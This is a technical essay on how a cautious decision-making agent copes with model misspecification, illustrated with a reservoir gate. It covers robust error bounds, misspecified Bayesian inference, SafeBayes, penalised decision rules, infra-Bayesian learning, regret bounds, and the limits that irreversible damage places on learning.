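The relative cut, universal inference and the pessimistic agent's safety theorem all assume that the true model is one of the candidates. Most decision theorists have made the same assumption since Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in 1950. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) call this assumption often questionable, suggesting that everyone says a correct model exists but nobody knows where to find it.

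The assumption that the set contains the true environment is especially doubtful when the agent is small compared with its world. Suppose the reservoir agent has a thousand models and can run each for at most a million steps of computation per decision, so a decision takes up to a billion steps. If a dam upstream uses the same software, an exact model of the inflow has to reproduce the dam's decisions. Unless there is a shortcut, each of those decisions can take a billion steps to reproduce, a thousand times the limit for any model in the set.

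### A bound for models that are nearly right

A weaker assumption is that some model in the set is close to the truth. Let η be the total variation distance between the true distribution of an action's outcomes and that model's distribution, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities. Changing the model's distribution into the true one moves at most η of the probability from some outcomes to others. The worst such move takes it from the best outcome to the worst, which lowers the expected utility by ηB. Therefore

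true expected utility ≥ lowest expected utility in the set − ηB.

The agent doesn't need to know which model is close, because the lowest value in the set is at most that model's value.

If every reservoir model predicts +10 for opening the gate and outcomes run from −1,000 to +10, then B is 1,010 and the true value of opening the gate is at least 10 − 1,010η. This is positive if η is below 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because opening the gate is worth exactly 10 − 1,010η if the true chance of disaster (−1,000) is η and the result is otherwise +10.

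A designer can build this margin into the unanimity test by requiring every model to predict a gain of more than ηB. If the default is risky, the margin has to be 2ηB, because the closest model's estimate might be too high for the action and too low for the default. The agent then acts as if its set included every environment within distance η of each model.

It is hard to know η because it has to cover what happens when the gate opens, and a model can match every reading for years while the gate is shut and still be wrong about that. If the spillway is certain to fail and every model assigns probability 1 to it holding, η is 1. The bound then falls to −1,000, the worst possible result, so it guarantees nothing.

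### How small errors grow over time

A model that is nearly right about each day can be badly wrong about a year. Suppose its forecast for the next day is always within η of the truth, whatever has happened so far. Imagine running the model and the true environment side by side, keeping their histories identical for as long as possible. They part on any given day with probability at most η, so the probability that they have parted by day H is at most

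1 − (1 − η)^H, which is never more than Hη.

A model that ignores a daily failure risk of η reaches the first of these limits exactly.

With η = 0.0001, the distance after one day is far below the gate's limit of 0.0099. After 365 days it can be 0.036, more than three times that limit. For a year-long plan that is worth +10 under every model and has the same worst outcome, the daily error must be below about 0.000027. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* defines this distance over k steps and notes that it never falls as k grows and never exceeds 1. There is no guarantee from the models once the distance reaches 1.

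If the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 every day, the errors add up faster. The expected reward on day h can be wrong by up to hη, so the total over H days can be wrong by up to ηH(H + 1)/2. If the pessimistic agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, its value on the scale from 0 to 1 can be wrong by up to η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a one-step error η of 0.01, this bound is 1, the full width of the scale, so it guarantees nothing.

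These are worst cases. An error about today's water level may fade within weeks as the river returns to its usual flow, but damage such as a broken dam does not fade with time.

### Where the posterior settles

When the true model is outside the set, more data can remove bad models but can't make the posterior settle on the true one. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk with the first study of how the posterior behaves in this case, in 1966. For independent observations, and under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy of the truth with respect to the model. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends this to much richer classes of models.

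Each observation z adds ln[P(z)/Q(z)] to the log of the ratio of model P's weight to model Q's. On average, this increment equals the truth's relative entropy with respect to Q minus its relative entropy with respect to P. If P is even slightly closer to the truth by this measure, its weight eventually exceeds Q's by an enormous factor.

The model closest to the true environment overall may not be the best at predicting harm. Suppose that each time a gate opens, it produces a high or low water-level reading and, independently, may cause a disaster. Of two models, one is right about the readings and the other about the disasters.

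| | Truth | Level model | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of disaster | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Value of opening the gate | −10.2 | +8.99 | −10.2 |
| Relative entropy of the truth | 0 | 0.041 | 0.087 |

The agent has records of 1,000 openings at similar dams, with 500 high readings and 20 disasters. If the two models started with equal weight, the level model outweighs the risk model by about 10^20 to 1 after these records, even though the level model predicted only one disaster. Any practical cutoff excludes the risk model, so the agent opens the gate.

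The risk model loses because half the records are low readings, and each low reading counts against it more than a high reading counts in its favour. Disasters favour it too, but they are only one record in fifty. If the agent had scored the models on disasters alone, the risk model would have won by nearly 10^18 to 1. This is one reason to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result carries over to this case if the theories closest to the truth take the place of the true theory. But a limit on harm under the closest theory doesn't limit actual harm. Here the risk is 0.001 under the closest theory, while the actual risk is 0.02. A much smaller relative entropy would have been enough for safety, because the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the relative entropy. This bound guarantees that η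 is below 0.0099 if the relative entropy is below about 0.0002, which is roughly 1/200 of the level model's.

When the agent's own choices determine what it observes, the posterior may not settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling with two actions and two wrong models. In one of its cases, each model looks worse whenever the agent relies on it, so the agent keeps switching between them. In this analysis, how well the agent does depends on both the models' accuracy and whether they recommend the same action.

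### A linear model that Bayes' rule makes worse

Even with independent data, convergence to the closest model needs stronger conditions than convergence to a true one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual conditions are not enough. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports a failure of convergence for linear models, which are among the most common statistical tools.

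Each point in their data depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The candidate models predict y from x with polynomials of various degrees. They all assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, which is false because half the points have no noise. The class still includes the flat line y = 0, which has the smallest relative entropy, makes the best predictions by squared error, and predicts its own average error correctly.

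The posterior should therefore settle on the flat line, which started with substantial weight. But in Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, which use many independent predictors instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data grew, and the predictions were poor. The points at (0, 0) cause the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left those points out, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

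An average of many complex models can behave unlike any one of them, and in particular it can imitate noise that varies from place to place. This average gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, so the complex models keep their weight under Bayes' rule, even though each one predicts y badly.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising each likelihood to a power r, the learning rate:

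new weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^r.

Setting the learning rate r to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means the agent never learns. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm picks r from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and measures how badly, on average, a single model drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next observation. It then chooses the value with the lowest total. Scoring the average of the models' predictions instead, as a Bayesian would, tends to pick a rate near 1 and doesn't help. In an example with polynomials and 100 points, SafeBayes chose about 0.4. Across the experiments, it predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the models were wrong, and hardly worse when they were right. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether ordinary Bayesian inference fails this way on real data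 needs further study.

For the reservoir agent, a lower learning rate lets an objecting model keep more of its weight when it predicts badly. If all twenty models started at 0.05 and the objector fell to 0.001 by predicting badly, a rate of 0.4 would instead leave it with about 0.0107, just above the break-even weight, so even an averaging agent would keep the gate shut. If the objector started at 0.001 and predicted as well as the others, the rate would make no difference. A lower rate also wouldn't help the risk model enough, since the odds against it would still be 10^8 to 1. Slower learning helps when the posterior fails to settle on the closest model, but not when the closest model is wrong about harm.

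### Penalising departures from the models

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues leave the learning alone and change the decision rule. Their decision-maker has a set Q of structured models, each with some scientific motivation, and fears that none is correct. She therefore also considers every other distribution, which they call an unstructured model, but counts it less the further it is from Q. She scores an action a by

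V(a) = the lowest value, over all distributions p, of E_p[u(a)] + C(p),

where C(p) is the distance from p to the nearest structured model. They describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

In the most convenient version, C(p) is λ times the relative entropy of p with respect to the nearest structured model. The score then depends only on the structured models:

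V(a) = the lowest value, over all q in Q, of −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(a)/λ)].

A small λ means a strong fear of error. As λ grows, the rule approaches maxmin over Q. The rule also has a unanimity version, in which an action must score at least as well as the default under each structured model after the same allowance for error.

The ordinary unanimity and maxmin rules correspond to putting an infinite penalty on every model outside Q and its mixtures, which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call being misspecification neutral. By that standard, the reservoir agent is very cautious about which of its models is right but takes no precaution against all of them being wrong.

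The penalty also gives a guarantee. Since V(a) is the lowest value over all distributions, including the true one T,

E_T[u(a)] ≥ V(a) − C(T).

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) states the same bound for losses in statistical estimation. If the penalty is B times the total variation distance, V(a) is the lowest expected utility in Q, and the bound reduces to the earlier one with ηB.

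Suppose every structured model puts the chance of disaster at 0.001. With λ = 1,000, opening the gate scores 8.26, the same as under the smooth rule with θ = 0.001. Its true value is guaranteed to be positive if the relative entropy is below 0.0083. This condition holds for true risks from 0.001 up to about 0.0073, seven times the models' figure.

If a disaster has probability zero under every structured model, the belt excludes it, as a relative-entropy ball would, and the gate would score +10 at every λ. One of the axioms requires this exclusion by making the decision-maker indifferent between two actions that are certain to give the same result under every structured model. Without that axiom, the designer could use κ times the total variation distance as the penalty, but the gate would stay shut for any κ up to 1,000, and the penalty would have no effect for κ above 1,010.

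Andrews and colleagues let a researcher trust some of a model's implications, such as an average, without trusting the whole distribution. Similarly, a designer could exclude departures from the model that change the river's average flow, if long records support that average. The researcher still has to choose how much to worry about error, though Andrews and colleagues also study rules that adapt to different degrees of error.

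Other recent work softens the worst case over Q. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses a softer criterion that separates the fear that every model is wrong from the dislike of not knowing which one fits best. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) adds a parameter for fear of misspecification to a Bayesian rule, so that in the long run the decision-maker does not underestimate the statistic she cares about.

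Prior weights also need a new meaning if no model is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading a model's weight as the probability that it is the best approximation to the truth, according to the chosen distance. Cutting models by weight then keeps the best approximation, which in the water-level example is the model that underestimates the risk.

### A class large enough to contain the truth

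The opposite remedy is to include so many models that the true one is surely among them. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set of possible errors is too large, there may be little of value left to say about the decision.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests a class of models based on what a computer program can describe, and says that this makes it "innocuous" to assume the class contains the true model. However, computing the posterior is then not guaranteed to be feasible. An agent that finds the exact best action over all computable environments is not itself computable, so a world containing another such agent may still lie outside the class.

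The size of the class also affects the cut. If the prior halves with every bit of description and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe (about 125 characters of text), its prior weight is roughly 10^−301. To keep the true environment in the set with 99% confidence, the relative cut needs an α of about 10^−303, which allows up to 10^303 models in the set, more than any computer could search for the worst forecast.

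The contrived twins return too, because a cutoff low enough to keep a true model that takes 1,000 bits to describe also keeps twins that add only a short clause to it. An agent without a mentor then stays with the default action.

Adding a single model can have the same two effects. If the spillway is cracked, adding a model of the crack can reduce η from 1 to 0. But the agent will then keep the gate shut whether or not the crack exists.

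## Can an agent learn when each hypothesis is itself a set of environments?

An agent without an exact model of a river may be unable to predict what the dam upstream will release, but still be right that the spillway holds with probability at least 0.999 each time the gate opens. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses partial descriptions like this as its hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post in which they introduced the theory (Appel under the pen name Diffractor), mentions a sequence in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn and use that regularity even if the sequence as a whole is too complex to predict.

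Agents that learn about each other particularly need partial descriptions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Bob plays such a strategy while Alice plays one from the class, Alice's assumption about Bob may be false.

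### Value and regret

A hypothesis h gives each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment then picks a distribution over outcomes. h is true if the environment always picks from the set h gives for that action. The environment's choice can vary between rounds and depend on everything that has happened so far. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because a narrow one and a wide one may both allow what the environment does.

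The value of an action under h, and the value of h itself, are

v_h(a) = the lowest expected reward of a over the distributions that h allows,

V_h = the highest v_h(a) over all actions.

Under the hypothesis about the spillway, opening the reservoir gate is worth at least 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = +8.99, and keeping it shut is worth 0, so V_h is 8.99. The hypothesis is true even of worlds far too complex for the agent to simulate, as long as the spillway holds often enough. A badly cracked spillway would make it false, so the agent still needs a true hypothesis, though not a complete model.

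If h* is the true hypothesis, the agent's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V_h* − the agent's expected total reward.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant times T^p, with p less than 1. This bound must hold whichever hypothesis in the class is true and whatever the environment does within that hypothesis. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

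*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example about traffic lights. One road crosses two others at separate junctions. Residents of a neighbourhood take one of those two roads to the beach and the other to the cinema. The expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and cinema are both constant, but the city knows neither. The split between beach and cinema can change from day to day for any reason, including the timing of the lights.

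Each hypothesis specifies the two constants but not the split. Under Kosoy's formula for waiting time, one of the plans with the best worst case gives both junctions the same timings, because the expected total wait then doesn't depend on the split. The city can learn how long to make each light without learning to predict where people will go.

### Updating without abandoning a good plan

If an agent updates each distribution in a set separately, it can lose its reason for following a plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with two environments. In both, a fair coin lands and the agent then names a side. In COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in.

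Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails helps in COPY and does not lower the reward in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the expected reward for the whole plan, depending on what the agent says when the coin shows heads.

| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to answer "tails" if the coin lands heads. When it does land heads, updating rules out neither environment, because heads had probability one half in both. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

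The infra-Bayesian update also records what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This offset is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding it to the expected reward from heads gives the values in the table, so the agent still answers "tails". Each item in the agent's set therefore has to include a distribution, a scale factor for the probability of what the agent has seen, and an offset. The offset depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in the other case.

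This also deals with the irrelevant coin that kept the gate shut under epsilon-contamination with ε = 0.005. Suppose the agent had planned to open the gate whatever the coin showed, and the coin lands heads. With the offsets included, the worst case is 4.95 for opening the gate and −0.025 for keeping it shut, so the agent opens it as planned.

### Where the veto enters

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways for an infra-Bayesian agent to combine hypotheses. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and contains every weighted combination that takes one member from each hypothesis. A Knightian mixture puts the members of all the hypotheses into one set, without weights.

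In a classical mixture, the choice of a member from one hypothesis doesn't restrict the choice from another. The lowest value of the weighted sum is therefore the weighted sum of the lowest values:

value of a = the sum, over all hypotheses h, of w(h) × v_h(a).

The value of a Knightian mixture is the lowest value of any of its members, so the reservoir agent's decision depends on how its designer groups the twenty models.

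| Grouping | Value of opening the gate |
|---|---|
| The objector is a separate hypothesis with weight 0.001 | +8.99 |
| The objector shares a hypothesis with one of nineteen equally weighted models | −43.2 |
| All twenty models form a single hypothesis | −1,000 |

Keeping the gate shut is worth 0 in every case, so the agent opens it only under the first grouping. The objector makes the same prediction under every grouping, but it blocks the action if the hypothesis containing it has more than the break-even weight of 0.0099. Within a hypothesis, a contrived model has as much influence as a well-supported one.

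Epsilon-contamination is a special case of the first formula. It gives weight 1 − ε to a hypothesis that contains only the trusted model, and weight ε to a hypothesis that contains every model in some class.

Giving a contrived twin its own hypothesis doesn't always remove the twin's veto, because its weight can still rise above the break-even point as other models lose weight. If every model is its own hypothesis, infra-Bayesian averaging gives the same answer as ordinary Bayesian averaging.

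### Exploring between hypotheses

Learnability requires the agent to eventually do well under every hypothesis in the class, including those with little weight, rather than maximize this weighted average. The agent therefore has to find out which hypotheses are true. The learning algorithms evaluate each hypothesis by its worst case, then act as if the most favorable hypothesis were true.

Kosoy and Pathak give a simple algorithm for this. It starts with a small guess about the average outcomes the environment can produce, and plays each chosen action for a block of rounds. If it has no guess for some action, it tries that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case under its current guess. If a block's average result falls outside the guess, the algorithm enlarges the guess to include that result. A guess that is too small makes actions look better than they are, so the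 agent tries them and finds out that the guess was wrong.

With blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds, this algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). At the reservoir, an agent using it would open the gate because nobody knows what will happen, and in a run of 1,000 rounds it would open the gate about 100 times before reconsidering. A unanimity agent, by contrast, doesn't try an action if any of its models predicts a disaster.

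### How quickly an agent can learn

Kosoy's thesis studies hypotheses that impose linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. It gives an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In some cases where the best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin, regret grows only logarithmically. The √T rate also applies to Kosoy's example of a doctor treating a patient with three symptoms. Studies have partly described how two of the symptoms respond to the drugs, but the third is so hard to predict that the hypotheses leave it unspecified.

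Appel and Kosoy improve the bound for this type of problem from one that grows with Z² to one that grows with Z, where Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. With ten dimensions, this factor is 10 instead of 100. The bound also gets worse as the constraints get closer to tangent to the boundary of the set of possible probabilities.

They also characterize which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn, using a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the agent has a forecast for each action. Some hypotheses will be hard to tell apart from that forecast using evidence from the next action. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent could miss if one of those hypotheses were true, even if it chooses its action as well as possible. A hypothesis is close to the forecast, and so hard to tell apart from it, if the forecast nearly fits inside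 the hypothesis's sets. The coefficient is called "fuzzy" because hypotheses slightly further away also count, but less.

Let ε be how much a hypothesis may differ from the forecast. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough forecasts, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the class is not learnable. The upper and lower bounds on the speed of learning differ. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the best possible regret lies between about T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), ignoring the regret that forecasting adds.

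The forecasts can come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts violate it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's rewards. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep winning for long. With N hypotheses, the total squared forecasting error measured against a true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

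For twenty hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 8.3, and adding a thousand contrived hypotheses raises it only to about 12.2. A contrived hypothesis therefore does little harm to forecasting. But adding hypotheses can also increase the coefficient, so the total loss from learning may rise much more.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to episodic tasks, which restart after H steps. With S states and A actions, their bound on regret over T episodes grows roughly as H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the √T rate.

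Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a narrower problem, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret grows as √T, the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so those versions almost certainly have no efficient algorithm. A designer who wants both a realistic hypothesis class and an efficient learner may have to accept approximations that these guarantees don't cover.

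### A lower standard than hindsight

Regret against V_h* can be zero even if the agent misses a large and obvious gain. Aryal and colleagues describe an agent with two levers that each pay 1 or 0. The chance of a payout may change every round, but stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The second lever has the better worst case, so an infra-Bayesian agent with this single hypothesis always pulls it. If the actual chances are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, the agent earns about 400 over 1,000 rounds and has no regret, but always pulling the first lever would have earned about 700.

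A harder standard compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight, which gives an expected regret of 300 here. Aryal and colleagues defend sticking to the second lever because an adversary could make the first one look attractive and then lower its payout. But if the adversary sets both chances before seeing which lever the agent pulls, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits keep this regret to the order of √T, so the agent could meet the harder standard in this example.

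In larger problems this may be impossible in practice. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, let an adversary choose a new model from a class each round and measure regret against the best fixed decision. The difficulty depends on the class together with all mixtures of its members. Adding the mixtures changes nothing for ordinary bandits with finitely many actions, but for multi-step problems it can make the coefficient that measures difficulty exponentially larger. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such problems in which regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They use the lower standard to avoid this result.

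The lower standard also suits the traffic lights better. The usual methods for infinitely many possible timings need the reward to vary in a regular way with the timings, but drivers might suddenly change their route when a red light lasts longer than a certain time. Kosoy's hypotheses do not specify this reaction.

Adding narrower hypotheses can recover much of what is lost under the lower standard. Suppose the agent with two levers also has a hypothesis under which the first lever always gives a reward with probability 0.7. If both hypotheses are true, the agent must have low regret under each, so its average reward has to approach 0.7. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, a successful learner does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. But the agent may never use a regularity that appears in none of its hypotheses, however long that regularity lasts.

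### The trap experiment

Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In their main test, one of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A risky world differs from a safe one only in that the better lever can also cause a loss of 1,000. The reported figures imply that the chance of this loss is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds.

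The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which lever gives more reward but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents average over both. The researchers measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. This table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with the Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
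|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with a correct prior did exactly as well as the worst-case rule in the mostly risky worlds. With the wrong prior, it kept pulling the lever with the higher reward and had a catastrophe in about two thirds of the runs. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

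The comparison depends on how wrong the prior is. If the agent knows which lever gives more reward and thinks the world is risky with probability q, that lever is worth 0.7 − 10q and the other is worth 0.3. A Bayesian agent that considers only the next pull therefore avoids the trap whenever q is above 4%. The tested prior was 1%, although 99% of the worlds were risky. A prior of 10% would still have been badly wrong, but it would have made the agent cautious.

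In the mostly safe worlds, the median infra-Bayesian run lost 0.4 per round in 99 of its 100 rounds. The risky world alone could rule out an action because the designers combined it with the safe one without weights, as in the third grouping at the reservoir. If they had given the two worlds separate weights, the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian.

The program's other tests were simpler. With ordinary weights throughout, it matched a Bayesian agent exactly. On the bandit with changing chances, it chose the lever with the better worst case, but so would a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed chances. It was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects the agent to make. The agent took only that box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which was the best policy for the payoffs used, but it already knew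 those payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

These problems are small, with a finite number of outcomes, few hypotheses and no lasting state. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly. The experiments show that the update and decision rules can run on a computer, but they don't test the regret bounds that Kosoy and Appel proved.

### When a wide hypothesis leads to inaction

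One participant in the online discussion feared that a wide hypothesis would keep an infra-Bayesian agent from ever acting. Whether it does depends on what the hypothesis allows to happen under the default. If it allows any result from any action, including a disaster while the gate stays shut, every action has the same worst case. The hypothesis then adds the same amount to every action's score and doesn't change the ranking, however much weight it has.

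A hypothesis has a much larger effect if it guarantees safety while the gate stays shut but allows anything after it opens. If such a hypothesis has a weight of 0.05 and all the others predict +10, it lowers the value of opening the gate to −40.5. A designer who knows the default well and the alternatives poorly may write such hypotheses without intending to favour inaction.

The usual answer is to use narrower hypotheses, as in the example with the two levers. But an agent at the reservoir would have to open the gate many times to confirm that the spillway holds in 999 of 1,000 openings.

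### Damage that can't be undone

The learning results assume that a mistake doesn't spoil later rounds. In Kosoy's bandits, each action has the same credal set every time, and in Appel and Kosoy's multi-step tasks, each episode starts afresh. Neither setting includes lasting damage, such as a broken dam. Kosoy hopes later work will extend the bandit framework to problems with a lasting state, but no algorithm can learn safely in every such problem.

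Suppose one hypothesis says that an open gate gives a reward of 10 a day. Another says that the first opening breaks the dam, after which the reward is −10 a day forever. Keeping the gate shut gives a reward of 0, and the agent can't tell the hypotheses apart until it opens the gate. If it first opens the gate after τ of 1,000 days, its regret is 10τ under the first hypothesis and at least 10 × (1,000 − τ) under the second. The two regrets add up to at least 10,000 for any τ, so at least one of them is 5,000 or more. The same argument works for any number of days, so regret grows linearly with the number of days and the class is not learnable.

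Combining the two hypotheses into one would make the class learnable, but only by lowering the standard. The most the agent can guarantee is then 0, which it gets by never opening the gate. By that standard it has no regret, even if opening the gate would have been safe and worth 10 a day.

The agent could also consult a mentor who knows whether the gate is safe. Otherwise, it has to either accept some risk based on its prior or stay with the default. The optimistic algorithms would try the gate, so they are unsuitable where one mistake can cause permanent damage.

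### Who decides what belongs together?

Kosoy's traffic example suggests a way to build the hypotheses. The designer starts with an ordinary model or simulation and separates the unknown quantities that stay roughly constant from those that change unpredictably. The constant ones identify the hypothesis, because the agent can learn them, and the adversary chooses the rest.

At the reservoir, the water released by the upstream dam belongs in the second group. A crack in the spillway is harder to place. Because it's a fixed fact, it seems to call for a separate hypothesis with its own weight. But the agent can't learn whether the crack exists while the gate stays shut, which suggests leaving the question unresolved within each hypothesis. The agent can open the gate if the crack is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 0.001, but it keeps the gate shut if each hypothesis leaves the question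 unresolved, even if the crack is very unlikely.

A designer can also group environments unintentionally while trying to save computing time. For example, they might start with a prior over detailed models and replace each model with a simpler hypothesis that contains it. If the simpler hypothesis for G leaves out what happens after the gate opens, it also contains the contrived twin B. B then blocks the action with the full weight of that hypothesis.
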